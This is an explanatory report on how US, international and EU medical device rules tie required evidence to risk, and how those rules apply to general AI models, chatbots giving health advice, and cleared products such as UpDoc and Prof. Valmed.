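# What counts as adequate evidence before a general AI model takes a high-stakes role

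## How do medical device rules decide how much evidence is enough?

Medical device regulators ask for more evidence when a product is riskier, and they judge risk largely by what the maker intends the product to do. This approach suits a pacemaker or a blood test, which does one job, but it suits the AI models behind today's chatbots much less well. Someone can ask the same model to draft a letter to a landlord and then ask whether chest pain can wait until morning. A bad answer to the second question could do far more harm, yet the company that built the model may never have stated a medical purpose for it.

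Understanding the rules requires a few definitions. A *general model* is an AI model built for many tasks rather than one stated purpose, and it is called a *foundation model* when someone builds a product on it. A *frontier model* is a general model at or near the current limit of capability. Users interact with a *product*, which is a model together with its instructions, data sources, safeguards and interface. A *role* is a defined job that someone gives to a model, with specified users, setting, powers and supervision. For example, "sorting patients in one emergency department, with a nurse reading every output" is a role, but "medical AI" is too broad to be one. The *intended use* is the purpose a maker gives a product, which regulators judge from its claims, labelling and design. An *evidence tier* links a level of risk to a level of required proof.

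Evidence comes in four main kinds. A *benchmark* score measures how well a model does on a fixed, reusable set of test items with a scoring rule. *Simulated use* tests a product on invented cases, with actors, recruited users or other software playing the user, so no patient's care is at stake. A *prospective trial* is planned in advance and follows real users or patients as they use the product. *Postmarket surveillance* means collecting evidence of performance and harm after release, and acting on it. In *shadow deployment*, a step short of a trial that affects care, a hospital runs the product on live cases but keeps its outputs out of decisions. Performance figures also need a *comparator*, such as a typical clinician or current care. The evidence for many AI devices on the market is closer to a benchmark than to a trial. It comes from what device researchers call a retrospective study,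 in which the maker runs the software on stored cases from past patients and compares its answers with a reference.

### Classes and routes in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over software only where it meets the legal definition of a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress took several kinds of software out of that definition, including software for running a health facility, for keeping patient records and for healthy living unrelated to any disease. Some decision support went too, if it gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. A letter-drafting tool therefore never meets the FDA's evidence rules. A tool that its maker sells to patients for advice on chest pain does. (What counts as the intended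 use of a general model is a dispute of its own.)

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices are low risk, and their makers must follow only the general controls that apply to all device makers, which require them to register and list the device, run a quality system and report adverse events. Class II devices are moderate risk, and the FDA can add special controls for each type of device, such as a performance test or a warning on the label. Class III devices are high risk, and typically sustain life or could cause serious harm if they failed.

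The rules for all three classes are meant to meet the same standard, which the statute calls "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under federal regulations, a device is safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. Both judgements must rest on "valid scientific evidence", which ranges from well-controlled investigations to well-documented case histories but excludes isolated case reports and unsupported opinion. The standard sets the conclusion the FDA must reach but not the type of study needed to reach it, which in practice depends mostly on the device's route to market.

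Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. Because the comparison is with the predicate, a maker can get clearance without showing that patients fare better with the device than without it, and often without a new clinical study.

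De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk products that have no predicate, so the maker has to show directly that general controls, plus special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, and the product can serve as a predicate for later devices. Class III devices go through premarket approval, where the maker must use clinical evidence to establish that the device itself is safe and effective. Under all three routes, the FDA judges a device at one point in time, although a maker that expects to update its software can file a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists future changes and their tests for the FDA to approve in advance.

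In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diabetic eye test. Clinic staff photograph the retina of a person with diabetes, and the software reports whether the image shows more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. No doctor reads the image first. IDx-DR had no predicate, so it went through the De Novo route and was placed in Class II. Its maker had run a prospective trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, and the FDA then wrote special controls that require clinical performance data from later products of the same type. A later eye test can therefore take the 510(k) route and still need clinical data, so the route is only a rough guide to how much evidence the FDA requires.

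There is no comparable case for a general model. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, and as far as the Congressional Research Service could tell, none of them used generative AI, the kind that produces free text or images. In March 2026 the agency gave a breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's patient-facing generative application. The designation is meant to speed up review but does not allow the company to sell the product.

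### The international grid and the EU's Rule 11

The American classes depend a good deal on precedent. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, offers a more explicit way to judge risk from a stated purpose. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) combines two factors, the patient's condition and the weight of the software's output in the decision. The condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It is serious if accuracy is still vital, for instance to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but the intervention is not normally urgent. Otherwise it is non-serious. An output that treats or diagnoses leads to action at once or soon. One that drives clinical management helps with a diagnosis or guides the next test or treatment, and one that informs triggers no action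 in the near term.

The table gives the resulting IMDRF category, from I (lowest impact) to IV. The brackets show the EU class that the Medical Device Coordination Group assigned to the same cell in its 2019 guidance.

| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU: III) | III (EU: IIb) | II (EU: IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU: IIb) | II (EU: IIa) | I (EU: IIa) |
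| Non-serious | II (EU: IIa) | I (EU: IIa) | I (EU: IIa) |

In IMDRF's examples of how the grid applies, a risk score for colorectal cancer in a high-risk population is Category III, one for stroke or heart disease is Category II, and one for migraine in healthy people is Category I. The three scores have nearly the same function, so the difference in category comes from the condition. Function can also change the category when the condition stays the same. Software that itself identifies a skin lesion as malignant or benign is Category IV, while software that tracks a lesion's growth to supplement information the clinician already has is Category III.

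The eye test is not among the examples, but it fits Category III. It diagnoses, and retinopathy fits the definition of a serious condition better than a critical one, since a few days' delay rarely causes sight loss. But under a note to the definitions, a serious situation counts as critical when lay people use the software without support from specialised professionals. A version for patients to use alone at home would therefore be Category IV, even with identical code. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a supplement to the grid, states the general principle that two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use are distinct devices. It also suggests what a statement of intended use should cover, including the disease, the patients, the users and the place of the output in the clinical workflow,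 and advises against open-ended wording.

The advice matters because software whose maker's statement covers several conditions falls into the category of the most serious one. A general model whose maker candidly stated that it "diagnoses whatever the user describes" would fall into Category IV, even if nearly all its conversations were about headaches.

IMDRF acknowledges that its grid has limits. It lists the strength of the clinical evidence and the user's ability to detect a wrong output among the things that affect patient safety, but neither counts as a separate factor in the category. The grid ranks impact but is not a regulatory classification, so each regulator still has to decide what proof each rank requires.

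EU law ties the evidence a medical device needs to its risk class, which can be I, IIa, IIb or III. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, as the class rises, the safety and performance requirements tighten and the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses conformity before the product can carry the CE mark. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is IIa or IIb, and all other software is class I. Makers in every class must produce a clinical evaluation, but as a general rule the regulation requires a new clinical investigation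 only for class III devices and implants.

The 2019 guidance would put the eye test in class IIb. A strict reader could argue for class III, because the blindness that follows a missed case is irreversible. The guidance assigns class IIa to all three cells that IMDRF puts in its lowest category. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, says that virtually no medical software counts as class I, the lowest class, under the rule's present wording, and that the rule has been heavily criticised.

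That may change, because on 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules. An evaluation had found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service. A lower class would spare a maker the notified body's assessment, which Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm, regards as the key benefit. Lawyers disagree about how far the new Rule 11 goes. Gleiss Lutz expects software for diagnosis or treatment to fall generally into class I, which it considers a fundamental change. *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, in Solicitors Journal, describes the amendments as modest, with almost all medical software still in class IIa or above. A Commission official told a meeting that the aim was to align the rule with the IMDRF grid and that turning a matrix into words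 is "very complicated", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The lawyers' disagreement seems to support this. The Parliament's public health committee has since adopted a position that largely retains the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the proposal is not yet law.

### The evidence behind authorised AI devices

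On paper, riskier devices need more evidence. The American record gives little chance to see this in practice, because nearly all AI devices are in Class II, which can include both a worklist organiser and an autonomous diagnostic test. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices authorised up to 2023 and lists them all as Class II. Three had premarket approval, the Class III route, so the coding may be slightly off.

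The largest survey of the evidence behind these products is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, PLOS Digital Health). The researchers listed every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025, using the agency's own list and a catalogue from the American College of Radiology. They used a program to search the FDA's 510(k) summary pages for links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the public trial registry, then searched PubMed for publications from the trials it found. Reviewers read each registry record by hand. They counted a trial as patient-centred only if its primary endpoint was something like death, major illness, hospital readmission, quality of life or the ability to function, rather than accuracy or time saved.

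Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a link to a registered prospective trial. Twelve of these trials had posted results, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a patient-centred primary endpoint, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and three measured process, such as workflow efficiency. Nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, and companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

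The team describes all 34 as prospective, but its own table codes four as retrospective. The search could find a trial only if the FDA's page linked to it, so a company that ran a study but left the registry number out of its summary would count as having none. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed studies and that they had no comparison group of devices without AI. More important for the question of tiers, they did not systematically extract each device's class, degree of autonomy or level of physician oversight, so they can show that outcome trials are rare, but not whether they are rare where the risk is highest.

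An earlier review used a different source document and got a more favourable result. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the FDA's public summaries for all 903 AI devices listed up to the end of August 2024 and recorded whether each reported a clinical performance study of any design. The summaries reported a study for 505 devices (56%), explicitly stated that there was none for 218, and were unclear for 180. Among the 505 devices, 193 had retrospective studies, 41 had prospective studies without randomisation, and 12 had randomised trials. The summaries gave no study design for the other 259. Even sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test catches, appeared for only 183 devices.

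By that count, about 6% of the 903 had a prospective study of some kind. A third, higher estimate comes from *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 decision summaries. The share describing a prospective evaluation stayed near 10% from 1995 to 2025, while the share mentioning testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over half. People checked the model's prospective-evaluation labels for a sample of 78 devices and agreed with 90% of them.

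The three figures differ mostly because the teams counted different things: a registry link, a stated study design, or a description anywhere in the summary. Roughly one device in forty to one in ten came to market with visible prospective evidence, and the usual evidence was accuracy on past cases. One would expect this from the 510(k) route, which over 90% of AI devices take and which requires equivalence to an earlier device, called the predicate. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that gaps in evidence can carry over from one device to the next, since the predicate may itself have had little clinical validation.

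### When accuracy may be enough

None of this proves that the FDA has been lax. Windecker and colleagues point out that some products may need no clinical study to show equivalence, such as software that generates worklists and links scans in a hospital's image archive. It would be absurd to require a trial with mortality as its endpoint for such a tool. The same reasoning applies to a tool that measures or marks something on an image that a radiologist will read anyway. If the output is easy to check, the clinician does check it, and clinicians already know how to act on a correct reading, then evidence that the reading is correct covers most of what matters. Congress took a similar view when it excluded software from the definition of a device if a professional can review the software's reasoning.

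The argument can even apply to an autonomous product. Earlier trials showed that laser treatment preserves sight in people with advanced retinopathy. An eye test that accurately finds those people can rely on that result, without anyone having to prove the treatment's value again, provided the patients then go to the eye clinic.

The PLOS figures give the reply some support. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices but only three of the 34 trials. In the other specialties, 31 of 298 devices have a linked trial, or about one in ten. In radiology, a specialist usually looks at the same image as the software, so part of the overall gap between devices and trials may be proportionate. This is only a hint, because the team did not record who checks each device's output.

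The weak point is the clinician's check of the tool's output. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, argues for comparing the tool alone, clinicians alone and clinicians with the tool, and for measuring outcomes "when relevant". He cites a review of 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere, in which people working with AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two working alone, especially when the task was to make a decision. A clinician's sign-off therefore doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. Accuracy figures for the software alone can't show whether clinicians catch its errors, but a fairly modest study of clinicians using it could.

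Abulibdeh and colleagues would require much more evidence. They want retrospective validation on diverse data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and afterwards an outcome trial of at least 2,000 people across several centres. They would also have the FDA require makers to register prospective trials in advance for every Class II and Class III AI device. They justify the figure of 500 by noting that most existing trials are smaller, not by calculating how many patients a given question needs. Because almost all the devices are in Class II, the worklist organiser would face the same demand as the eye test. The argument that low-risk devices need less evidence is a strong objection to a rule that broad. It is a much weaker defence of the present record, because nobody has yet sorted the 1,323 devices without a linked trial by whether a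 clinician really checks their output or it goes straight into care.

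## What is the intended use of a model that can do almost anything?

A device's class and route to market depend on the purpose someone has given it. The US regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR) defines that purpose as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. "Objective" means that the FDA infers the intent from what a company says and does, and doesn't have to prove what its managers privately had in mind. The developer of a general model can avoid mentioning medicine, or even tell users that the model's answers are not medical advice.

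### How the FDA infers a purpose

The most obvious evidence of a product's intended use is what the company claims on the label, in advertisements and in instructions. The FDA's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021) added the product's design or composition as evidence, Outsourced Pharma (2021) reported. A company could not avoid the device rules by labeling a working blood glucose meter a "novelty item".

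It is harder to say what follows when a company merely knows how people use its product. Under the older text, which FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* reproduces, a manufacturer that knew buyers would use a device for another purpose had to provide adequate labelling for that purpose too. This seemed to make companies answerable for any off-label use (use outside the purposes the FDA has authorised) that they knew about. The 2021 rule dropped that requirement. According to the law firm Skadden (2021), a firm no longer counts as intending an unapproved use solely because it knows that health care providers prescribe or use the product that way. But its knowledge can still count alongside other evidence. *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device Companies* (2021), from the law firm Sidley, called the resulting concept "potentially standardless".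 *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market Demand* (2022), from the advocacy group Washington Legal Foundation, argues that sales and distribution data cannot determine intended use on their own.

The developer's knowledge of how people use a general model may be the only evidence of its intended use, because the developer makes no medical claim and the design suits any text. The developer can hardly be unaware that people ask medical questions. A researcher told an FDA advisory committee that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. The 2021 wording protects a firm that knows how health care providers use its product, but it does not mention patients. It also concerns new uses of a product, which fits a cleared device better than a chatbot that the FDA has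 never reviewed. The FDA could therefore argue that a developer intends the medical use it knows about, though the rule does not require the agency to do so.

A "not medical advice" notice is also evidence about intent, but other evidence can outweigh it. WHOOP presented its fitness wearable as a wellness product. In July 2025 the FDA sent the company a warning letter alleging that it had marketed a blood pressure feature without clearance, and cited its promise of "medical grade" insights, according to National Law Review. The agency then held that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to hypertension, whatever the maker says. Six months later it abandoned that position, and it now accepts that such a feature can serve wellness alone, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). The purpose of a feature can therefore depend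 on the FDA's current policy as well as on the company's words.

European law also starts from the maker's purpose. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, note that a patient-facing model meant to inform diagnosis or treatment is likely to be a medical device. A model that its maker offers for general health information may fall outside device law, but data protection and consumer law still apply.

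### Decision support and wellness after the 2026 guidance

Some software with a clear medical purpose still falls outside the device definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the four conditions that decision support software must meet to be excluded. The software must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor. It must work on medical information, such as a discharge summary or a treatment guideline. It must give recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

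Software that gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment normally fails the third condition, because the FDA treats that output as a directive. In January 2026 the agency said it would not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. The FDA gives examples but no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate. This policy can cover software that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will oversee it as a device.

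The same leniency also depends on urgency. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can qualify for it, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which increases under time pressure.

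The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by telling clinicians how they developed and validated the software, what data they used and what their clinical studies found. A maker may therefore need a good account of its validation to stay outside the device rules, even though nobody at the FDA will review that account before sale. In the FDA's example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of studies fails the condition because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A general model that answers from its training data without traceable sources would probably fail for the same reason.

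None of this helps a product for the public, because the FDA says in the guidance that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the device definition. One of its examples is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from carbohydrates, blood glucose and expected exercise.

Consumer products can instead use the wellness policy in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which covers low-risk products for purposes such as sleep, fitness or stress management. A maker may mention a disease, for example by claiming that a balanced diet may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. The 2026 version extends the policy to non-invasive sensors that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose, provided that the output does not guide treatment. A product can tell users that a professional's evaluation may be helpful if the notice does not name a disease or call the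 reading abnormal. Since 2024, Dexcom has used generative AI to give personalised wellness advice to people who wear its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The company said that this needed no submission to the FDA, MedTech Dive reports. The FDA warns that coverage by the policy does not mean a product has been shown to be safe or effective.

ChatGPT Health, the health section of OpenAI's chatbot, fits neither exclusion neatly. The decision-support exclusion does not apply because its users are members of the public. The wellness policy could cover a conversation about sleep, but hardly one about whether a potassium result means the user should stop a drug. The remaining argument is that the product supplies information and is not intended to diagnose or treat anyone. That argument is stronger for a general chatbot than for a separate health product, whose name and design point to a purpose.

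The FDA is holding back for now on general chatbots. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said in January 2026 of tools that only provide information, like ChatGPT or Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion", according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). He added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns. This restraint has some merit, because a regulator that held every wrong answer against a chatbot would have to do the same to a search engine, and many people have no doctor to ask late at night. But unlike a search engine, which returns pages written for everyone, a chatbot can use a person's age, drugs and test results to recommend what that person should do. The FDA's own guidance treats recommendations to patients as a device function. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies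 market them for health.

A developer that doesn't market its model as a medical device submits no premarket file, so outsiders have to supply the evidence. Anil and colleagues found 24 studies of language models giving health information to patients, all of which tested some version of ChatGPT. Typically, researchers asked the chatbot common patient questions, and two to five experts graded the answers. The models did better on general topics than on specialised ones and often gave unreliable citations. The studies are a weak guide to current products because they used GPT-4 or earlier models. Grading an answer also doesn't show what a patient would do with it.

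The FDA applies its tests to each software function, and one product can combine device and non-device functions. This approach works well when a function, such as a dose calculator, has its own screen. In a general chatbot, users type every request into the same text box, and the function changes with the question.

### UpDoc: a conversation around a calculator

UpDoc, for example, accepted a narrow purpose for its product, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 (K253281) as prescription software for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, the company announced it on 25 June 2026 as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models.

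The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a more modest device, software that computes a patient's next insulin instruction from a clinician's plan. The clinician first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the glucose target. The patient then types, chats or speaks to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. One part of the software handles the conversation, and another computes the instruction.

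The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes the safeguards. The dose can change by no more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets another limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells them to seek medical attention rather than trying to interpret the symptom itself.

The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. Because the FDA accepted that the two products had the same intended use, the comparison could rest on fairly little evidence. The decision summary marks "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable", and the company's summary states that no clinical testing was performed. The evidence consisted of software documentation, cybersecurity testing and a usability study in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The decision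 summary concludes that they could do so without errors that would compromise safety, but it doesn't give the number of participants or an error rate.

Precedent helps explain why UpDoc needed no clinical data, while new products of the same type as the autonomous eye test do. UpDoc falls under a regulation for lung-function calculators that the FDA also uses for drug-dose calculators. That regulation has no detailed list of special controls, according to *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics.

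If the arithmetic is fixed and a clinician has set the limits, testing the software against its specification covers much of the risk. The conversation is the weak point, because the software may record a reading incorrectly. Suppose a patient whose target range is 80 to 130 says "one fifteen" and the software records 150. If this happened several mornings in a row, the calculator could follow its rules perfectly and still raise a dose it should have left alone. Innolitics also says the greatest risk from a language model here is passing on the wrong facts, rather than inventing a dose. Neither public summary reports how often the conversational software records a reading correctly. The approved plan for future changes requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose, but this doesn't protect against wrong inputs.

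Press reports described stronger evidence for UpDoc. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reported that evidence from a Stanford trial supported the clearance. Innolitics traces the company's work to that trial, a randomised study of a voice-based assistant for managing basal (long-acting) insulin, which ran from March 2021 to December 2022. The study may well have shaped the product, but the FDA's published account of the clearance does not rely on it. The study also could not have tested GPT-4, which was reportedly among the models UpDoc was using by January 2024, because OpenAI released GPT-4 after the trial had ended.

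The public record does not show whether the FDA thinks it cleared a language model. Neither summary names one. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics was unsure whether UpDoc meant K253281 or a newer clearance, although HLTH's later report gives K253281. The Congressional Research Service found that no authorised device appeared to use generative AI, but that finding came two weeks before the announcement, so it could have missed UpDoc. Timing cannot explain a later government statement. After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none enabled by generative AI, in an article that also quotes UpDoc's chief executive. Perhaps the cleared version contains no generative model, or perhaps the FDA does not count one that only collects inputs for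 a calculator.

Either way, the narrow product faced more scrutiny than a general one would. A patient can ask an ordinary chatbot how much insulin to take, and no agency will have tested whether it transcribes the spoken reading and does the arithmetic correctly. Companies have noticed the incentive to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work.

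### Prof. Valmed: a certificate for open questions

Prof. Valmed, a product certified in Europe, is closer to a general model. It answers health professionals' questions about diagnosis and treatment by searching a curated database of guidelines and literature and using a GPT-4 model to write the reply. In 2025 it became the first language model product to receive the EU's CE mark as a medical device, in Class IIb, according to Fraser. In the United States, a text-only tool that shows clinicians its sources might meet all four conditions for decision support and need no review.

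Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* that the company's certification tests are not public. They ran their own test in June 2025, asking the tool 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines, four times each. Two raters judged its answers correct for 76.2% of the questions, inaccurate for 14.6% and wrong for 6.9%. The tool refused the other three questions, all about diagnosing brain death. It did significantly better than eight of 16 other models or configurations from earlier studies and significantly worse than one, a reasoning model restricted to two neurology websites.

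*Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) tested the three systems on 60 written cases, including rare diseases. Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first in 23.3% of them, ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 26.7% and OpenEvidence, a free medical search tool, in 35.0%. No difference between any two systems was statistically significant, though with 60 cases the study could easily have missed a real one. Prof. Valmed also often cited sources that seemed unrelated to the question.

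The certificate may still be useful despite these results. Kremer and colleagues argue that certification exists to secure risk management, traceability and quality control, not to maximise accuracy. The refusals on brain death look sensible and may be one product of that process. But neither study supports a doctor who takes the CE mark to mean that the tool is more accurate than an uncertified rival. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that certification may even slow the adoption of better models. Both teams acknowledge that the systems may have seen the test material during training.

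### Model, product or role

A regulator could set requirements for the model, for the product built on it, or for the role someone gives the product. Each choice makes different evidence possible.

Evidence about a model can serve many products at once. Its developer knows how it was trained, how it scores on benchmarks and what changed between versions, while a company that builds on it may know little of this. The FDA's August 2026 paper proposed confidential "master files", in which developers could voluntarily give the agency such information. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule may keep its recipe from the drug company but let the FDA see it. But a developer with no medical ambitions has little reason to volunteer, and a file on the model can't cover what others add later. In the neurology comparison, Prof.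 Valmed clearly beat a basic Perplexity model that searched the open web, but did only about as well as the same model restricted to two specialist sites. A regulator that had examined only the Perplexity model would have missed the difference made by restricting its sources.

Regulating the product means testing its instructions, data sources and interface along with the model. A company can run usability studies or a trial on a named version, and the regulator has someone to hold responsible if it fails. The FDA took this approach with UpDoc, and the EU took it with Prof. Valmed. But if the product depends on another company's model, an update to that model may change the product without users noticing. Evidence about the product is also of little use for judging uses outside the approved scope. UpDoc's labelling excludes type 1 diabetes, and the participants in its usability study had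 type 2. A doctor who prescribed it for a type 1 patient anyway could learn almost nothing about the risk from that study. Even if the company knew that some doctors did this, that knowledge alone would not give the product a new intended use.

Design can narrow that gap. According to the summaries, UpDoc's chat collects a fixed set of facts, so if a user asks about chest pain, it should lock and advise them to seek help. Prof. Valmed accepts any medical question, so its users can easily go beyond whatever the certification tests covered. A general chatbot has no gap only in a formal sense, because nobody has approved a medical scope that its use could fall outside.

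Evidence about a role can show a hospital what a product file leaves open, such as whether its own nurses catch the software's errors on a busy night, how often they override it, and whether patients do better than under current care. The hospital can also decide what the software may do alone, a boundary that McGuireWoods advises providers to define carefully and document. But every hospital has to do this work, and many lack the staff. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres like her own scrutinise AI tools closely, but that it often remains unclear who must ensure that performance does not decline.

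Someone also has to be responsible for the role. If a hospital uses a chatbot to advise patients, a regulator can ask the hospital for evidence. But when a patient at home asks a chatbot for medical advice, no institution has defined the role, chosen the version or arranged supervision. The developer is the only company with access to those conversations, and under current rules it can say that the chatbot was never intended to give medical advice.

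## How could risk tiers be set by role instead of by product?

Device law starts from a product and its maker's claims, so it is a poor fit for a model that can take on many jobs. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public about an alternative for generative AI, which would judge each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The same model might then need much more evidence for one job than for another.

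### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, part of the agency's device centre, leads the work. The FDA stresses that this is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. It proposes no policy change, sets no evidence requirements for companies, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas it describes. The FDA asked the public 26 questions in the paper, with answers due by 19 October, and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

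The FDA's discussion paper followed two meetings of the agency's digital health advisers, in November 2024 and November 2025. Many people had expected draft guidance next, and formal policy may now be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's wider policy on AI devices also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and the key guidance came years after the action plan of 2021. In the meantime the agency made policy case by case, accepting the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law. Individual clearances such as UpDoc's may likewise shape the rules for generative AI before any guidance does.

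The FDA bases its approach on how doctors are assessed, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skill rather than every possible case, and senior colleagues then supervise the doctor's work with patients. The FDA reasons that nobody can test software on every open-ended question either, so it suggests benchmark tests drawn from a list of ten elements, followed by clinical confirmation, which could range from a check on past cases to a prospective trial. The developer would test "the final user-facing device" and not the foundation model alone. The amount of testing required would depend on where the function sits on a risk grid.

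### The two-axis grid

One axis of the grid measures how independently a function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the four positions along it:

- *Non-directive information* leaves the next step open. An example is a score for someone's risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
- *Action-directing information* pushes the user towards a particular step, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
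- *Supervised action* means that the software itself does something, such as prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders, under a health professional's supervision.
- *Autonomous action* means that it does so with no one supervising.

The other axis measures how much harm could result if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high, even though the software only supplies information. Actions of the same kind can also differ in severity. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, which can cause fatal bleeding.

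The grid resembles IMDRF's, but IMDRF starts from how serious the patient's condition is, while the FDA considers what a wrong output could do. IMDRF's axis for the importance of an output also has no separate category for software that acts alone. That gap was minor in 2014 but is important for a model that can send a prescription to a pharmacy.

Placing a function on the first axis takes some judgement, because there is no sharp line between informing and directing. The FDA would judge an answer by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, more personal or more focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. This view of disclaimers is stricter than the law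 on intended use would suggest, since that law treats a notice as one piece of evidence among others.

A chatbot's role can also change during a conversation. Suppose a 58-year-old woman asks what causes tightness in the chest, and a chatbot lists muscle strain, anxiety and heart disease. That answer is non-directive. She then says that it started on the stairs and that she feels sick, and the chatbot replies that it sounds like a strain and can wait until morning. The chatbot is now directing her, even though its advice is to wait. The FDA is considering how to assess such products over realistic conversations rather than one answer at a time.

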